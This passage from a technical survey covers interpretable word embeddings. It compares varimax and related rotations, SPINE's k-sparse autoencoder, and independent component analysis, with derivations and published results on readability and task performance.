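The improvement over the original vectors is convincing because an orthogonal rotation leaves all distances between words unchanged, so the ratio can rise only if the top words on the new axes are more closely related. The lists of top words also show the improvement. Randomly chosen axes of the original skip-gram vectors had top words such as density, census, fourier, editor and photos. After rotation with parsimax, one axis had twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace and internet, another had four US states and Philadelphia, and a third had that, which, when, where and but.

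The comparison with sparse codes is much weaker. By this measure, sparse codes are less readable than the original vectors, but human judges found them more readable in both Faruqui and colleagues' and Templeton's experiments, with a wide margin in Templeton's. The measure probably underrates sparse codes. The paper doesn't specify which vectors it used to compute their distances. If it used the codes themselves, two related words with few atoms in common would count as far apart, which would push the ratio toward 1. This experiment can't settle whether people find rotated vectors easier to read than sparse codes.

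### Both ends of an axis

Rotated axes have negative values too, and Park and colleagues looked at the words at both ends. On average the two ends were about equally coherent, with ratios of 1.48 and 1.51 for quartimax, but within a single axis one end was usually clearer than the other. For example, one axis had *largest*, *oldest*, *longest*, *biggest* and *tallest* at one end and *were*, *hoc*, *recently*, *their* and *had* at the other.

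On some axes, the two ends hold words that follow each other in sentences, as in "rely on" or "many years", rather than words with opposite meanings. One axis had *depends*, *depend*, *rely*, *focused* and *focuses* at the positive end and *on*, *upon*, *onto*, *again* and *until* at the negative end. Another had *years*, *month*, *weeks*, *days* and *decades* at one end and *many*, *several*, *ago*, *numerous* and *various* at the other.

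Axes tended to be more readable when their top words had larger absolute values. The average absolute value of an axis's top words had a correlation of about 0.85 with its distance ratio. Park and colleagues raised the ratio for parsimax from 1.60 to 2.44 by reading each axis only from the end with the larger values.

### Performance on tasks

According to the abstract, rotated vectors outperform both the original vectors and the sparse codes on tasks and readability. The results for skip-gram are more mixed. The first row of the table shows the correlation with human ratings, and the other rows show the share of correct answers.

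| Task | Original | Sparse | Non-negative sparse | Varimax, perpendicular | Varimax, oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity | 0.374 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.374 | 0.422 |
| Analogies of meaning | 0.668 | 0.640 | 0.566 | 0.668 | 0.673 |
| Analogies of grammar | 0.652 | 0.594 | 0.480 | 0.652 | 0.624 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.741 | 0.751 | 0.761 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Type of question | 0.920 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.922 | 0.932 |
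| Baseball or hockey | 0.960 | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| Grouping three-word phrases | 0.812 | 0.836 | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.820 |

Rotation with perpendicular axes can't change the first three rows, because those tasks use only cosines, which it preserves. Most of the other differences from the original vectors are tiny. The gain on question types is one question out of 500, and the gain on film reviews is about five sentences out of 1,821. This kind of rotation is therefore best seen as preserving performance rather than improving it, which is still an advantage over sparse codes on analogies.

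The main gain was in word similarity and came from the oblique axes, which are less interpretable by Park and colleagues' measure. Sparse codes still did better on film reviews and phrases, but they had ten times as many dimensions.

### A measure that rotation can't improve

In the same year, Zobnin reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that rotation can't make axes more interpretable on average. The proof is correct, but it depends on how he measured interpretability.

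Put the word vectors, scaled to length 1, in the rows of a matrix W. Zobnin scores axis k by taking every pair of words, multiplying their values on the axis, multiplying the result by the dot product of the two words, and adding everything up:

interpₖ W = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢₖ Wⱼₖ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) = (WᵀWWᵀW)ₖₖ

The score is high when similar words have similar values on the axis. Now rotate the vectors by an orthogonal matrix Q. The dot products don't change, so the new score of axis k is (QᵀWᵀWWᵀWQ)ₖₖ. The sum over all axes is the trace of this matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, and a trace is the same before and after a rotation:

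tr(QᵀWᵀWWᵀWQ) = tr(WᵀWWᵀW)

Rotation can therefore only move the score from some axes to others.

An axis in the direction of a unit vector q scores qᵀ(WᵀW)²q. Zobnin writes this as (qᵀWᵀWq)², which is correct only if q is an eigenvector of WᵀW, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. For example, if WᵀW is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, the two eigenvectors score 9 and 1, for a total of 10. Two perpendicular axes at 45° to them score 5 each, so the total is still 10. The squared form would give 4 each, for a total of 8, which contradicts the trace argument that rotation leaves the total unchanged. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because both expressions are largest for the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

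Choosing the best axis, then the best axis perpendicular to it, and so on gives the axes of the singular value decomposition, which are the principal axes of the vectors (without subtracting the mean). Zobnin applied this method to several published Russian models. The leading axes of a fastText model corresponded to function words, foreign words sorted by language, surnames, vocabulary from Wikipedia's discussion pages and characters from fairy tales. Since the total is fixed, raising the scores of the leading axes lowers those of the later ones.

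The same decomposition explains how retraining a model changes its word vectors. Let W₁ and W₂ be the word matrices from two training runs, and suppose the similarities between words are almost the same, so W₁W₁ᵀ ≈ W₂W₂ᵀ. If the singular values are all different and none is zero, the two decompositions can share every factor except the last, a rotation, so W₂ ≈ W₁Q for a nearly orthogonal Q. Retraining mostly rotates the space, and the leading principal axes of the two runs match in almost the same order. For later axes, the singular values are so close together that the data no longer determine the individual axes.

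### Why varimax escapes the limit

Zobnin's score depends on the word vectors only through WᵀW, which contains the sum of squared coordinates on each axis and how pairs of axes vary together. WᵀW can stay the same when a rotation makes the vectors sparser. For example, the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) each have two nonzero coordinates. Turning the axes by 45° puts every point on an axis, at a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41 from the origin, so each has only one nonzero coordinate, but WᵀW is unchanged.

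| Quantity | Original axes | Axes turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| WᵀW | 4 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | the same |
| Total of Zobnin's score | 32 | 32 |
| Sum of absolute values | 8 | 5.66 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 8 | 16 |

Zobnin's score doesn't distinguish the original axes from the new ones, because it is 16 for each axis in both cases. Principal component analysis doesn't either, because every direction has the same variance. But each point has two non-zero coordinates on the original axes and only one on the new ones, so the L1 total and the fourth powers differ. The varimax score also differs, because the squared values on each axis change from 1, 1, 1, 1, which have no variance, to 2, 2, 0, 0.

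A rotation preserves the sum of squared entries, so concentrating that sum in fewer entries raises the sum of fourth powers and lowers the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm). Chen and Rohe (2020) use this link in *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis*. They want the rotation with the smallest L1 norm, but the absolute value is not differentiable at zero, which complicates the optimization. They therefore use a smoother criterion that leads to varimax, then apply soft-thresholding to set the small entries to zero.

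### When varimax finds the true factors

A rotation can make a table look simple without corresponding to anything real. Anderson and Rubin gave the standard objection in 1956, when they showed that all rotations fit equally well if the factors are Gaussian. Independent Gaussian values of equal variance have the same distribution after any rotation, so no method can recover the original axes.

Rohe and Zeng answer that the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables with this property, a result that Maxwell published in 1860. They assume that the factors are independent, have equal variance and are heavy-tailed, meaning their kurtosis is above the Gaussian value of 3. With unlimited data, the rotation with the highest varimax score then recovers the true factors, up to their order and sign. They also prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but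 not always, has a kurtosis above 3. By requiring zeros, Thurstone was therefore indirectly checking that the rotation could be identified.

The four points show why the true factors must have heavy tails for varimax to recover them. Suppose the factors were two independent coin flips, each worth 1 or −1. The four points would be the four possible outcomes, and the original axes would be the right ones. But varimax finds the axes that give a sparse description, whether or not the data arose that way. A coin flip has a kurtosis of only 1, so varimax would pick the axes at 45°, which are as far from the right ones as possible.

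Word vectors only partly meet the conditions. Many properties of words are rare, which makes heavy-tailed distributions more likely, but the properties are not independent. For example, a word for a country is nearly always a noun. The theory also assumes that there are no more factors than axes.

Sample size is another concern. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (Han and Zhang, 2022) shows that varimax fails to recover k factors with fewer than roughly k² samples, and succeeds with more than roughly k² times the squared logarithm of the sample size. For 300 axes, k² is 90,000. The vocabulary of Park and colleagues is about three times that, but guaranteed recovery would require around 14 million samples (ignoring unknown constants). The theory therefore neither guarantees recovery nor rules it out, and factors with a kurtosis close to 3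 need still more data.

All these guarantees apply only to the best possible rotation, which software may not find. Park and colleagues used gradient projection, an algorithm that improves a rotation in small steps and can get stuck in a local optimum. According to *Varimax rotation based on gradient projection* (2018), gradient projection needs from 10 to more than 500 random starting points to perform optimally. Park and colleagues don't mention using more than one, so better rotations of their vectors may exist. In simulations by Fukasaku and colleagues, who computed every candidate solution exactly, quartimax gave more interpretable results than varimax. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) proposes finding the rotation one row at a time instead.

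Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, tested whether embeddings have preferred directions that a rotation could find. They used CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same space. They took the principal components of the embeddings, scaled them to equal variance, and applied a different random rotation to each image's vector, which destroys any preferred directions. Then they compared the best varimax score before and after the random rotations. For photographs, the score was far higher before than after, but for images of pure noise it was not (p = 0.81). The test requires only a matrix of vectors, so it could be run on word embeddings too.

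### Choosing the axis in advance

Varimax finds axes whose meanings are not chosen in advance. If the property of interest is known beforehand, labeled words can determine its axis directly. *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (Dufter and Schütze, 2019) proposes one such method, called DensRay.

Suppose some words are labeled positive and others negative. For each pair of labeled words, take the difference d between their vectors. DensRay finds the unit vector q that maximizes the weighted sum of (q · d)² over pairs with different labels minus the weighted sum over pairs with the same label. This objective equals qᵀAq, where A is a symmetric matrix computed from the labeled words. The best q is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue, so the method doesn't need a search that could stop at a local optimum. The remaining eigenvectors are the other axes,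 and the whole transformation is a rotation.

Dufter and Schütze tested how well the position on such an axis predicts the sentiment or concreteness of words left out of the training list. The average rank correlation over eight tests in five languages was 0.581. An older method, Densifier, which searches for the axis by gradient descent, scored 0.580 but was less stable. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, did better than both at 0.618. The direction it uses to separate the two classes can also serve as an axis.

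Once a property has its own axis, one can also delete that axis. Dufter and Schütze removed a gender axis and measured how close occupation names were to "man" and to "woman". Before the removal, the largest gap in favor of "woman" was 0.23, for "actress". Afterward it was 0.11, for "lawyer". The gap for "hitman", which is closer to "man", fell from 0.14 to 0.08. Some gender information remains in the other axes, and Dufter and Schütze present the result only as an illustration.

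### Rotation against a larger dictionary

The most direct comparison between rotating axes and adding them comes from image embeddings. In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) trained a rotation of CLIP's 768 axes to make the embeddings sparse. Their method, CEDAR, rotates a vector, keeps only the k largest coordinates by absolute value, rotates the result back and adjusts the rotation to reduce the reconstruction error. During training, k is gradually lowered from 768 to 10.

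They compared it with sparse autoencoders, neural networks that learn a larger dictionary, in this case of 6,144 atoms, together with its codes. The table gives the average number of non-zero values needed for the same reconstruction quality. TopK keeps the k largest values for each image, while BatchTopK lets the number vary between images but keeps the average across a batch at k.

| Variance left unexplained | CEDAR | TopK | BatchTopK |
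|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.5 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| 30% | 5.4 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 35% | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

Kubaty and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent entanglement in embeddings comes from badly aligned axes rather than a shortage of dimensions. Their results partly support this. A rotation does about as well as TopK when a rough reconstruction is enough, but it falls behind when the reconstruction must be more accurate, and BatchTopK beats it at every level of accuracy. The sparse autoencoders' advantage doesn't prove that the embeddings hold more features than dimensions, since a larger dictionary can also describe an embedding with fewer numbers by giving common combinations of features their own atoms.

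Kubaty and colleagues also compared CEDAR with a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, which learns nested codes of increasing detail, in two user studies. In one, 23 participants compared lists of five concepts for each of eight images and tended to prefer CEDAR's. In the other, 22 participants more often marked CEDAR's concepts as relevant. Both methods take their concept names from a fixed vocabulary, so the participants were judging the names as well as the axes. Neither study included BatchTopK, the strongest competitor on reconstruction.

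## SPINE, a k-sparse autoencoder for word vectors

*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) proposed the rule used by the TopK autoencoders that were compared with rotation on image embeddings. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns the input into a list of hidden values, one for each hidden unit, and its decoder turns that list back into the input. Encoding a new vector takes little more than a matrix multiplication, which is much faster than solving the optimization problem that sparse coding requires.

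Some earlier autoencoders also had sparsity penalties, but these limited how active each unit was across the whole training set. All the units can meet such a limit even if some inputs activate hundreds of them. Makhzani and Frey directly limited the number of units active for each input.

### Keeping the k largest values

For an input x, the network computes the hidden values

z = Wᵀx + b

It then keeps the k largest, sets the others to zero, and reconstructs the input as

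x̂ = Wz + b′

The encoder and decoder share the matrix W, whose columns are the atoms. Selecting the k active units is the only nonlinear step. Training reduces the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² by gradient descent, passing the error back only through those k units.

Keeping only the k largest weights leaves their values unchanged, whereas an L1 penalty shrinks the weights it keeps. In the earlier example with dot products (0.9, 0.3, −0.1), soft-thresholding gave the code (0.7, 0.1, 0), while keeping the two largest gives (0.9, 0.3, 0).

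Makhzani and Frey derive their method as a shortcut for an existing sparse coding algorithm, which alternates between picking the k atoms that best match the input and calculating the weights that best reconstruct the input from them. In the earlier example with two of the three spokes present, the first step picks the right two but gives them half the weight they should have, and the second step raises both weights to 1. The k-sparse autoencoder picks atoms only once per input and replaces the exact calculation with a small gradient step on W.

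Picking once is enough if the atoms are sufficiently different from each other. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms, and suppose the true code has k positive weights, the largest being z₁ and the smallest zₖ. The other active atoms can lower an active atom's dot product by at most kμz₁, so it is at least zₖ − kμz₁. An inactive atom's dot product is at most kμz₁. The selection therefore finds the right atoms if

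kμ ≤ zₖ / (2z₁)

This condition is demanding. SPINE uses 1,000 atoms in 300 dimensions, and the Welch bound implies that at least one pair of them has an absolute cosine of 0.048 or more. The guarantee therefore covers at most 10 active atoms, even with equal weights, though the selection may still work with more.

A small k can also leave some units permanently inactive, which Makhzani and Frey call dead units. In the first passes through the data, the same few units are selected for most inputs, and only selected units learn. To avoid this and still end with k = 15, Makhzani and Frey started with k = 100, lowered it steadily over the first half of training, and held it at 15 for the second half.

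### What k did to features and accuracy

Makhzani and Frey tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and NORB, which contains photographs of toys in five categories. With 1,000 hidden units and k = 100, the atoms for MNIST were small fragments of pen strokes. With k = 40, the strokes were longer because fewer atoms had to account for the whole digit. With k = 10, the atoms covered so much of the image that they no longer divided digits into parts. On small patches of natural photographs, the method learned localized edge detectors, much like those Olshausen and Field had found with sparse coding.

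They trained a logistic regression classifier on the hidden values to measure how useful the features were. The table shows the share of test images the classifier misclassified. A dropout autoencoder switches off random hidden units during training, and a denoising autoencoder learns to restore corrupted inputs.

| Features | MNIST | NORB |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 7.20% | 23% |
| Dropout autoencoder | 1.80% | 10.1% |
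| Denoising autoencoder | 1.95% | 9.5% |
| k-sparse, k = 40 (MNIST) or 200 (NORB) | 1.54% | 10.4% |
| k-sparse, k = 25 or 150 | 1.35% | 8.6% |
| k-sparse, k = 10 or 75 | 2.10% | 9.5% |

The middle value of k did best on both MNIST and NORB, and a poor choice of k cancelled the advantage over the other autoencoders. The classifier worked best with denser codes than those used in training, with 75 values kept instead of 25 for MNIST and 300 instead of 150 for NORB. When Makhzani and Frey used the features to initialize two-layer networks and trained those further, dropout autoencoders had lower error on both MNIST (0.85% against 0.97%) and NORB (7.0% against 7.4%).

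These experiments measured accuracy. The only evidence on readability was pictures of the atoms, which work for pen strokes but not for word vectors.

### SPINE's two sparsity losses

SPINE (sparse interpretable neural embeddings) is an autoencoder for existing word vectors. Subramanian and colleagues call it k-sparse in an older, looser sense from lecture notes by Andrew Ng, meaning that with high probability at most k units are active for any input. SPINE tries to achieve this with penalties instead of selecting the k largest values.

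The encoder multiplies a word vector by a matrix, adds a constant for each unit, and applies a capped ReLU, which sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The decoder is linear and has its own weights. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus two penalties, each with its own coefficient.

The first penalty, the average sparsity loss, limits how active each unit is across the vocabulary. If ρₕ is the average value of unit h over all training words and ρ* is the target, the loss is

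ASL = Σₕ max(0, ρₕ − ρ*)²

Only units whose average activation is above the target add to the loss, so a unit that is never active adds nothing. Subramanian and colleagues set the target to 0.15. If every value were exactly 0 or 1 and every unit were at the target, each unit would be active for 15% of the words, and the average word would have 150 active units out of 1,000, half as many as the numbers in the original vector.

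An average doesn't determine how the values are spread. Suppose a unit has the values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) on four words. Its average is 0.5, the same as for (1, 1, 0, 0), so the average sparsity loss is the same for both. But the first unit is active for every word and says little about any of them, while the second separates two words from the other two. The partial sparsity loss distinguishes the two cases. For each word, it adds up

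PSL = Σₕ zₕ(1 − zₕ)

over all units, and then averages over the words. Over the four words, z(1 − z) sums to 4 × 0.25 = 1 for the first unit and to 0 for the second.

The slope of z(1 − z) is 1 − 2z. Near zero, the slope is close to 1, so the loss pushes small values toward zero about as steadily as an L1 penalty would. Above 0.5, the slope is negative and the loss pushes values up toward 1, whereas L1 would keep shrinking them. A unit with the value 1 for every word also has no partial sparsity loss, but the average sparsity loss penalizes it.

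The formula is also the reason values are capped at 1. With an ordinary ReLU, a value of 3 would contribute 3 × (1 − 3) = −6, so the network could lower its loss without limit by making values larger. A sigmoid also keeps values between 0 and 1, but it never outputs exactly zero.

SPINE's partial sparsity loss penalizes values between 0 and 1, the values that let SPINE express how strongly a word has a property. Subramanian and colleagues criticize an earlier method because its binary axes can't express this. All words that reach the cap on an axis also share the same maximum value, so sorting can't rank them against each other.

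### Training, and a test of L1

Subramanian and colleagues took published 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors for the 17,000 most frequent words, and used 15,000 for training and 2,000 for choosing the settings. The autoencoder had 1,000 hidden units. During training they added Gaussian noise to the inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for GloVe and 0.2 for word2vec, which made the codes 6% sparser at a similar reconstruction error. The partial sparsity loss had a larger effect, making the codes 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec, also at a similar reconstruction error.

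Subramanian and colleagues also replaced both losses with an L1 penalty. The axes became as coherent by an automated score only when the penalty was strong enough to make reconstruction poor. At the same reconstruction error, the two original losses gave more coherent axes. They give no figures for this comparison, and no people judged the L1 version.

One explanation in the SPINE paper is that the L1 penalty depends only on the total activity, not on how it is spread across units. For example, with two units and four words, the first unit could be 0 for every word and the second 1 for every word, or each unit could be 1 for two of the words and 0 for the others. The L1 penalty is 4 in both cases, although the units in the first case carry no information. With a target of 0.15, the average sparsity loss is 0.85² ≈ 0.72 in the first case and 2 × 0.35² ≈ 0.25 in the second, so it favors spreading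 activity across units.

An autoencoder can use both hard selection and sparsity penalties. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) applies the penalties to the hidden values of a TopK autoencoder before the selection.

### The word intrusion test

Subramanian and colleagues ran the word intrusion test described earlier on SPINE vectors, the original vectors, and sparse codes from Faruqui and colleagues' method, which they shortened to 1,000 dimensions to match SPINE. They tested 300 random axes from each kind of vector. Three paid workers answered each question, and when all three disagreed, the researchers picked one of their answers at random.

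| Vectors | Intruder found | All three workers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, original | 22.97% | 22% |
| GloVe, sparse coding | 28.18% | 21% |
| GloVe, SPINE | 68.35% | 47% |
| word2vec, original | 26.08% | 18% |
| word2vec, sparse coding | 41.75% | 28% |
| word2vec, SPINE | 74.83% | 48% |

SPINE leads sparse coding by 40 points for GloVe and 33 for word2vec. With 300 questions per condition, the margin of error on each gap is about ±7 points, so chance can't explain either gap.

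Agreement among workers is not enough to show that an axis is readable. All three workers would have agreed on 4% of questions if they had guessed independently. On the original GloVe axes they agreed on 22%, though their majority answer was barely better than guessing. They must often have agreed on a wrong word, perhaps because one of five unrelated words happened to stand out.

The top words also make more sense than those on the original axes. In the SPINE codes made from GloVe, one leading axis for "mathematics" has mathematical, equations, theory and quantum. The other two listed are about universities, one with sciences, honorary, faculty, chemistry and bachelor, and the other with university, professor, graduate, degree and bachelor. Both are coherent but largely repeat each other, which word intrusion doesn't penalize. In the codes made from word2vec, the leading axes for "remote"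 separate two of its senses, with villages, hamlet and huts on one axis and button, click and keyboard on another.

### Settings chosen for coherence

Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings with an automated measure of topic coherence from Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*. Such measures check whether the top words of a topic tend to occur near each other in a large body of text. One of those that Lau and colleagues tested scores each pair of words a and b by

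log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

where P(a, b) is the probability that both occur within the same short stretch of text. The score is 0 if the words occur independently and 1 if they occur only together.

Lau and colleagues compared the average coherence of nine topic models with people's success at word intrusion. When both the topics and the word counts came from Wikipedia, the correlation was 0.93. Tuning for coherence is therefore close to tuning for word intrusion, the final test. This is a reasonable way to build readable axes, but the competing method wasn't tuned for coherence. Subramanian and colleagues ran it with the settings recommended by Faruqui and colleagues, who had chosen them by word similarity.

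Other evidence suggests the baseline could have done much better. In Templeton's test, also on randomly chosen axes, the same method scored 77% on fastText vectors. The original fastText vectors scored not much higher than GloVe and word2vec did here, so the method's higher score probably isn't due to an easier test. But the input vectors, vocabulary and scoring all differed, so comparing 77% with SPINE's 68% or 75% doesn't show which method is better.

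Samadi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2020) make a fairer comparison in *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain*. They trained GloVe and skip-gram vectors on medical papers, converted them to 1,000 dimensions with both methods, and tuned both for coherent axes. They evaluated the axes using 93 categories of medical terms instead of asking people. For each axis, they found the category whose words were most concentrated at one end, and the axis's score was the percentage of that category's words found there.

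| Vectors | Original | Sparse coding | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 8.6 | 9.9 | 18.1 |
| Skip-gram | 9.6 | 12.3 | 16.7 |

SPINE still did better, so unequal tuning doesn't fully explain its advantage. For "insulin", the strongest axis in the SPINE codes from GloVe had the words rosiglitazone, hyperinsulinemia, igf, hyperglycemia and pioglitazone, all related to insulin or diabetes. The strongest sparse coding axis had influencing, lobes, macrovascular, abiotic and hydatid.

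Subramanian and colleagues did not test rotated vectors. They cite Park and colleagues and argue that a neural network is more expressive than a rotation, but greater expressiveness doesn't guarantee more readable axes. Park and colleagues used an automated distance ratio instead of human judges, so the two papers' results can't be compared.

### Performance on tasks

The next table gives accuracy in percent on six classification tasks, and the rank correlation with human ratings, times 100, for word similarity.

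| Task | GloVe | Sparse coding | SPINE | word2vec | Sparse coding | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 71.4 | 71.8 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 72.7 |
| Type of question | 82.8 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Baseball or hockey | 95.5 | 95.6 | 96.2 | 92.8 | 95.6 | 94.0 |
| Atheism or Christianity | 79.4 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| IBM or Mac | 71.7 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
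| Grouping three-word phrases | 73.1 | 70.3 | 74.9 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 75.4 |
| Word similarity | 66.8 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 62.8 |

SPINE beat the original GloVe vectors on all six classification tasks but beat the original word2vec vectors on only three. Averaged over the six tasks, SPINE scored one point higher than sparse coding for GloVe and 1.4 points lower for word2vec. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the gains over the original vectors to axes that capture salient properties directly. The gains could also come from giving the classifier more inputs, as with the longer codes of Faruqui and colleagues. On word similarity, SPINE had the lowest score for both sets of vectors.

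Using 2,000 or more hidden units made the axes more coherent but severely reduced performance on the tasks, while using 500 made the axes less coherent. Subramanian and colleagues give the extreme case of one unit per word, which would be perfectly readable but contain no information about which words are similar.

### Later tests of SPINE

All of these results depend on a vocabulary of 15,000 frequent words. In *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (2018), Şenel, Utlu and colleagues trained SPINE with its published settings on GloVe vectors for 287,847 words. Over 13 word-similarity tests, its average correlation with human ratings was 0.207, compared with 0.552 for the original vectors and 0.538 for sparse coding. Its accuracy on analogies was 13%, compared with 71% for the original vectors and 55% for sparse coding.

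Vocabulary size alone may not be the cause. Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding*, trained SPINE on word2vec vectors for 58,687 English words. On the largest of three similarity tests, the correlation fell only from 0.72 with the word2vec vectors to 0.66 with SPINE's. They kept SPINE's best result from a long training run, while Şenel and colleagues used settings meant for a much smaller vocabulary. SPINE's settings don't seem to work reliably on a new vocabulary.

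Prouteau and colleagues also repeated the intrusion test in French, with a SPINE model trained on news text with a vocabulary of 323,000 words. Nineteen master's students looked for the intruder among four words and could say that they were unsure. They identified it in 36% of cases, and in another 20% they hesitated between two words, one of which was the intruder. If they had been made to guess when unsure, they would have been right about half the time, which is better than the 25% expected by chance but well below SPINE's English results. The questions were probably harder, because the vocabulary was larger and most names had been removed. The researchers didn't test the original French vectors, so we can't tell from this experiment how much SPINE improved them.

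SPINE was also unstable. Across ten English models, more than 80% of a word's nearest neighbors typically changed from one SPINE model to another, compared with 38% to 50% for word2vec. Part of the change comes from the word2vec vectors that SPINE takes as input, but SPINE clearly adds to it. The models must differ in more than the order of their axes, because reordering the axes wouldn't change a word's neighbors. Someone who labels the axes of one SPINE model therefore can't assume that another training run will produce the same concepts.

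## Independent component analysis of word embeddings

Independent component analysis (ICA) keeps the original number of axes, as varimax does, but rescales the vectors before rotating them. It began as a way to separate mixed signals. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, give the example of two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices. ICA recovers the voices from the recordings alone by assuming that the voices are statistically independent.

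ICA models a word's vector x as x = Ds, where s lists the hidden independent components and D is an unknown square matrix that mixes them. In sparse coding terms, the columns of D are atoms and s is the code. ICA has to estimate both D and s from the word vectors.

### Centring, whitening and rotating

The first step subtracts the average vector, so that every coordinate has a mean of zero. The second step, whitening, makes all coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. If the covariance matrix of the centred vectors is UΛUᵀ, with the principal directions in U and their variances on the diagonal of Λ, the whitened vector is

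z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ x

A direction with a variance of 4, for example, shrinks by half.

Whitening leaves only a rotation to estimate, which has just under half as many free parameters as an arbitrary square matrix. With the variance of each hidden component fixed at 1 and the whitened vector written as z = Rs, both z and s have the identity matrix as their covariance. RRᵀ must then be the identity, so R is a rotation (possibly with a reflection).

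The last step is to search for this rotation. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so a direction that mixes several components should look more Gaussian than one that contains a single component. Suppose two independent components both have an excess kurtosis of 6. A direction that mixes them with weights a and b, where a² + b² = 1, has an excess kurtosis of 6a⁴ + 6b⁴, which is 6 along either component and 3 halfway between them.

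Kurtosis is easy to analyse, but a few extreme values can dominate it. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend scores that grow more slowly, such as

J(y) = (E[log cosh y] − E[log cosh ν])²

where y = wᵀz is the position along a direction w, E is the average over the data, and ν is a standard Gaussian variable, for which the average is about 0.3746.

FastICA, the usual algorithm, starts from a random w of length 1 and repeats the update

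w ← E[z tanh(wᵀz)] − E[1 − tanh²(wᵀz)] w

Tanh is the derivative of log cosh. After each update, the algorithm rescales w to length 1, and it stops when the direction of w no longer changes. To find many components, it updates many such vectors and makes them perpendicular again after each update so that they don't all converge to the same component.

With y⁴/4 in place of log cosh, one can compute the update by hand. In the example with two components, it turns the amounts a and b into 6a³ and 6b³ before rescaling, so it cubes their ratio. If a and b start at 0.8 and 0.6, three updates reduce b/a from 0.75 to 0.42, 0.075 and finally 0.0004, which isolates one component almost perfectly.

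### What ICA can identify

Like varimax, the last step cannot single out a rotation if the data are Gaussian. After whitening, the density of Gaussian data is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin and so is the same after every rotation. ICA can recover all the components only if at most one of them is Gaussian.

ICA also leaves the order and sign of the components undetermined, since reordering or flipping them along with the columns of D gives the same vectors. PCA ranks its axes by variance, but ICA cannot because whitening makes all variances equal. Researchers therefore need a convention, such as flipping each axis so that its longer tail is positive.

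ICA is closely related to varimax. On whitened data, varimax maximizes the sum of fourth powers, which is equivalent to maximizing total kurtosis. ICA can also find components that are flatter than a Gaussian, so it recovers the two coin flips that varimax failed to separate. A coin flip has an excess kurtosis of −2, which is further from zero than the −1 of the mixture that varimax selects.

Properties of words are not independent, so ICA only returns the most nearly independent axes it can find. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) studies the dependence that remains between these axes. FastICA returns as many axes as the user requests, up to the number of dimensions, even if some contain only noise.

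### The link with sparse coding

ICA and sparse coding can start from the same assumptions. Suppose that x = Ds plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each coordinate, and that the entries of s are independent, with the heavy-tailed Laplace density, proportional to exp(−√2|s|). The most probable code for x then minimizes

‖x − Ds‖² / (2σ²) + √2‖s‖₁

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the earlier sparse coding objective, with λ = 2√2σ². The L1 penalty therefore corresponds to the belief that components are usually near zero and occasionally large.

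Now remove the noise and let D be square and invertible. Only one code reproduces x exactly, s = Wx with W = D⁻¹, so only W remains to be learned. Putting the Laplace density into the likelihood that Hyvärinen and Oja give for noise-free ICA, the log-likelihood of T vectors is

−√2 Σ|wⱼᵀxₜ| + T log|det W| + a constant

where the sum runs over all vectors xₜ and all rows wⱼ of W. The determinant stops W from shrinking all the codes to zero, much as the penalty on atom length did in sparse coding. If the data are whitened and W is a rotation, its determinant has an absolute value of 1 and the term disappears. Maximum likelihood then selects the rotation with the smallest total absolute value, the same L1 norm that sparse coding penalizes. The log cosh function is a smooth stand-in for the absolute value: it is close to |y| − log 2 for large y and to y²/2 near zero.

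The two methods differ once any of these conditions fails. With more atoms than dimensions, D has no inverse, and the penalty determines which of many exact codes is used. With noise, Wx is no longer the best code. Hyvärinen and Oja show that if W is a rotation, soft-thresholding Wx gives the best estimate. Plain ICA has no such threshold, so its codes contain many small numbers but almost no exact zeros. Anyone who wants a short description of a word has to set the small values to zero afterwards.

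### Which components mean something

In *Independent Components of Word Embeddings Represent Semantic Features*, Musil and Mareček (2022) trained 512-dimensional word2vec vectors on a large corpus, mostly news, and computed 512 independent components from them. For each component, an annotator looked at the top 50 words at each end and the words for which that component was the strongest. The annotator found a meaning at one end of 378 components, both ends of 15, and neither end of 119.

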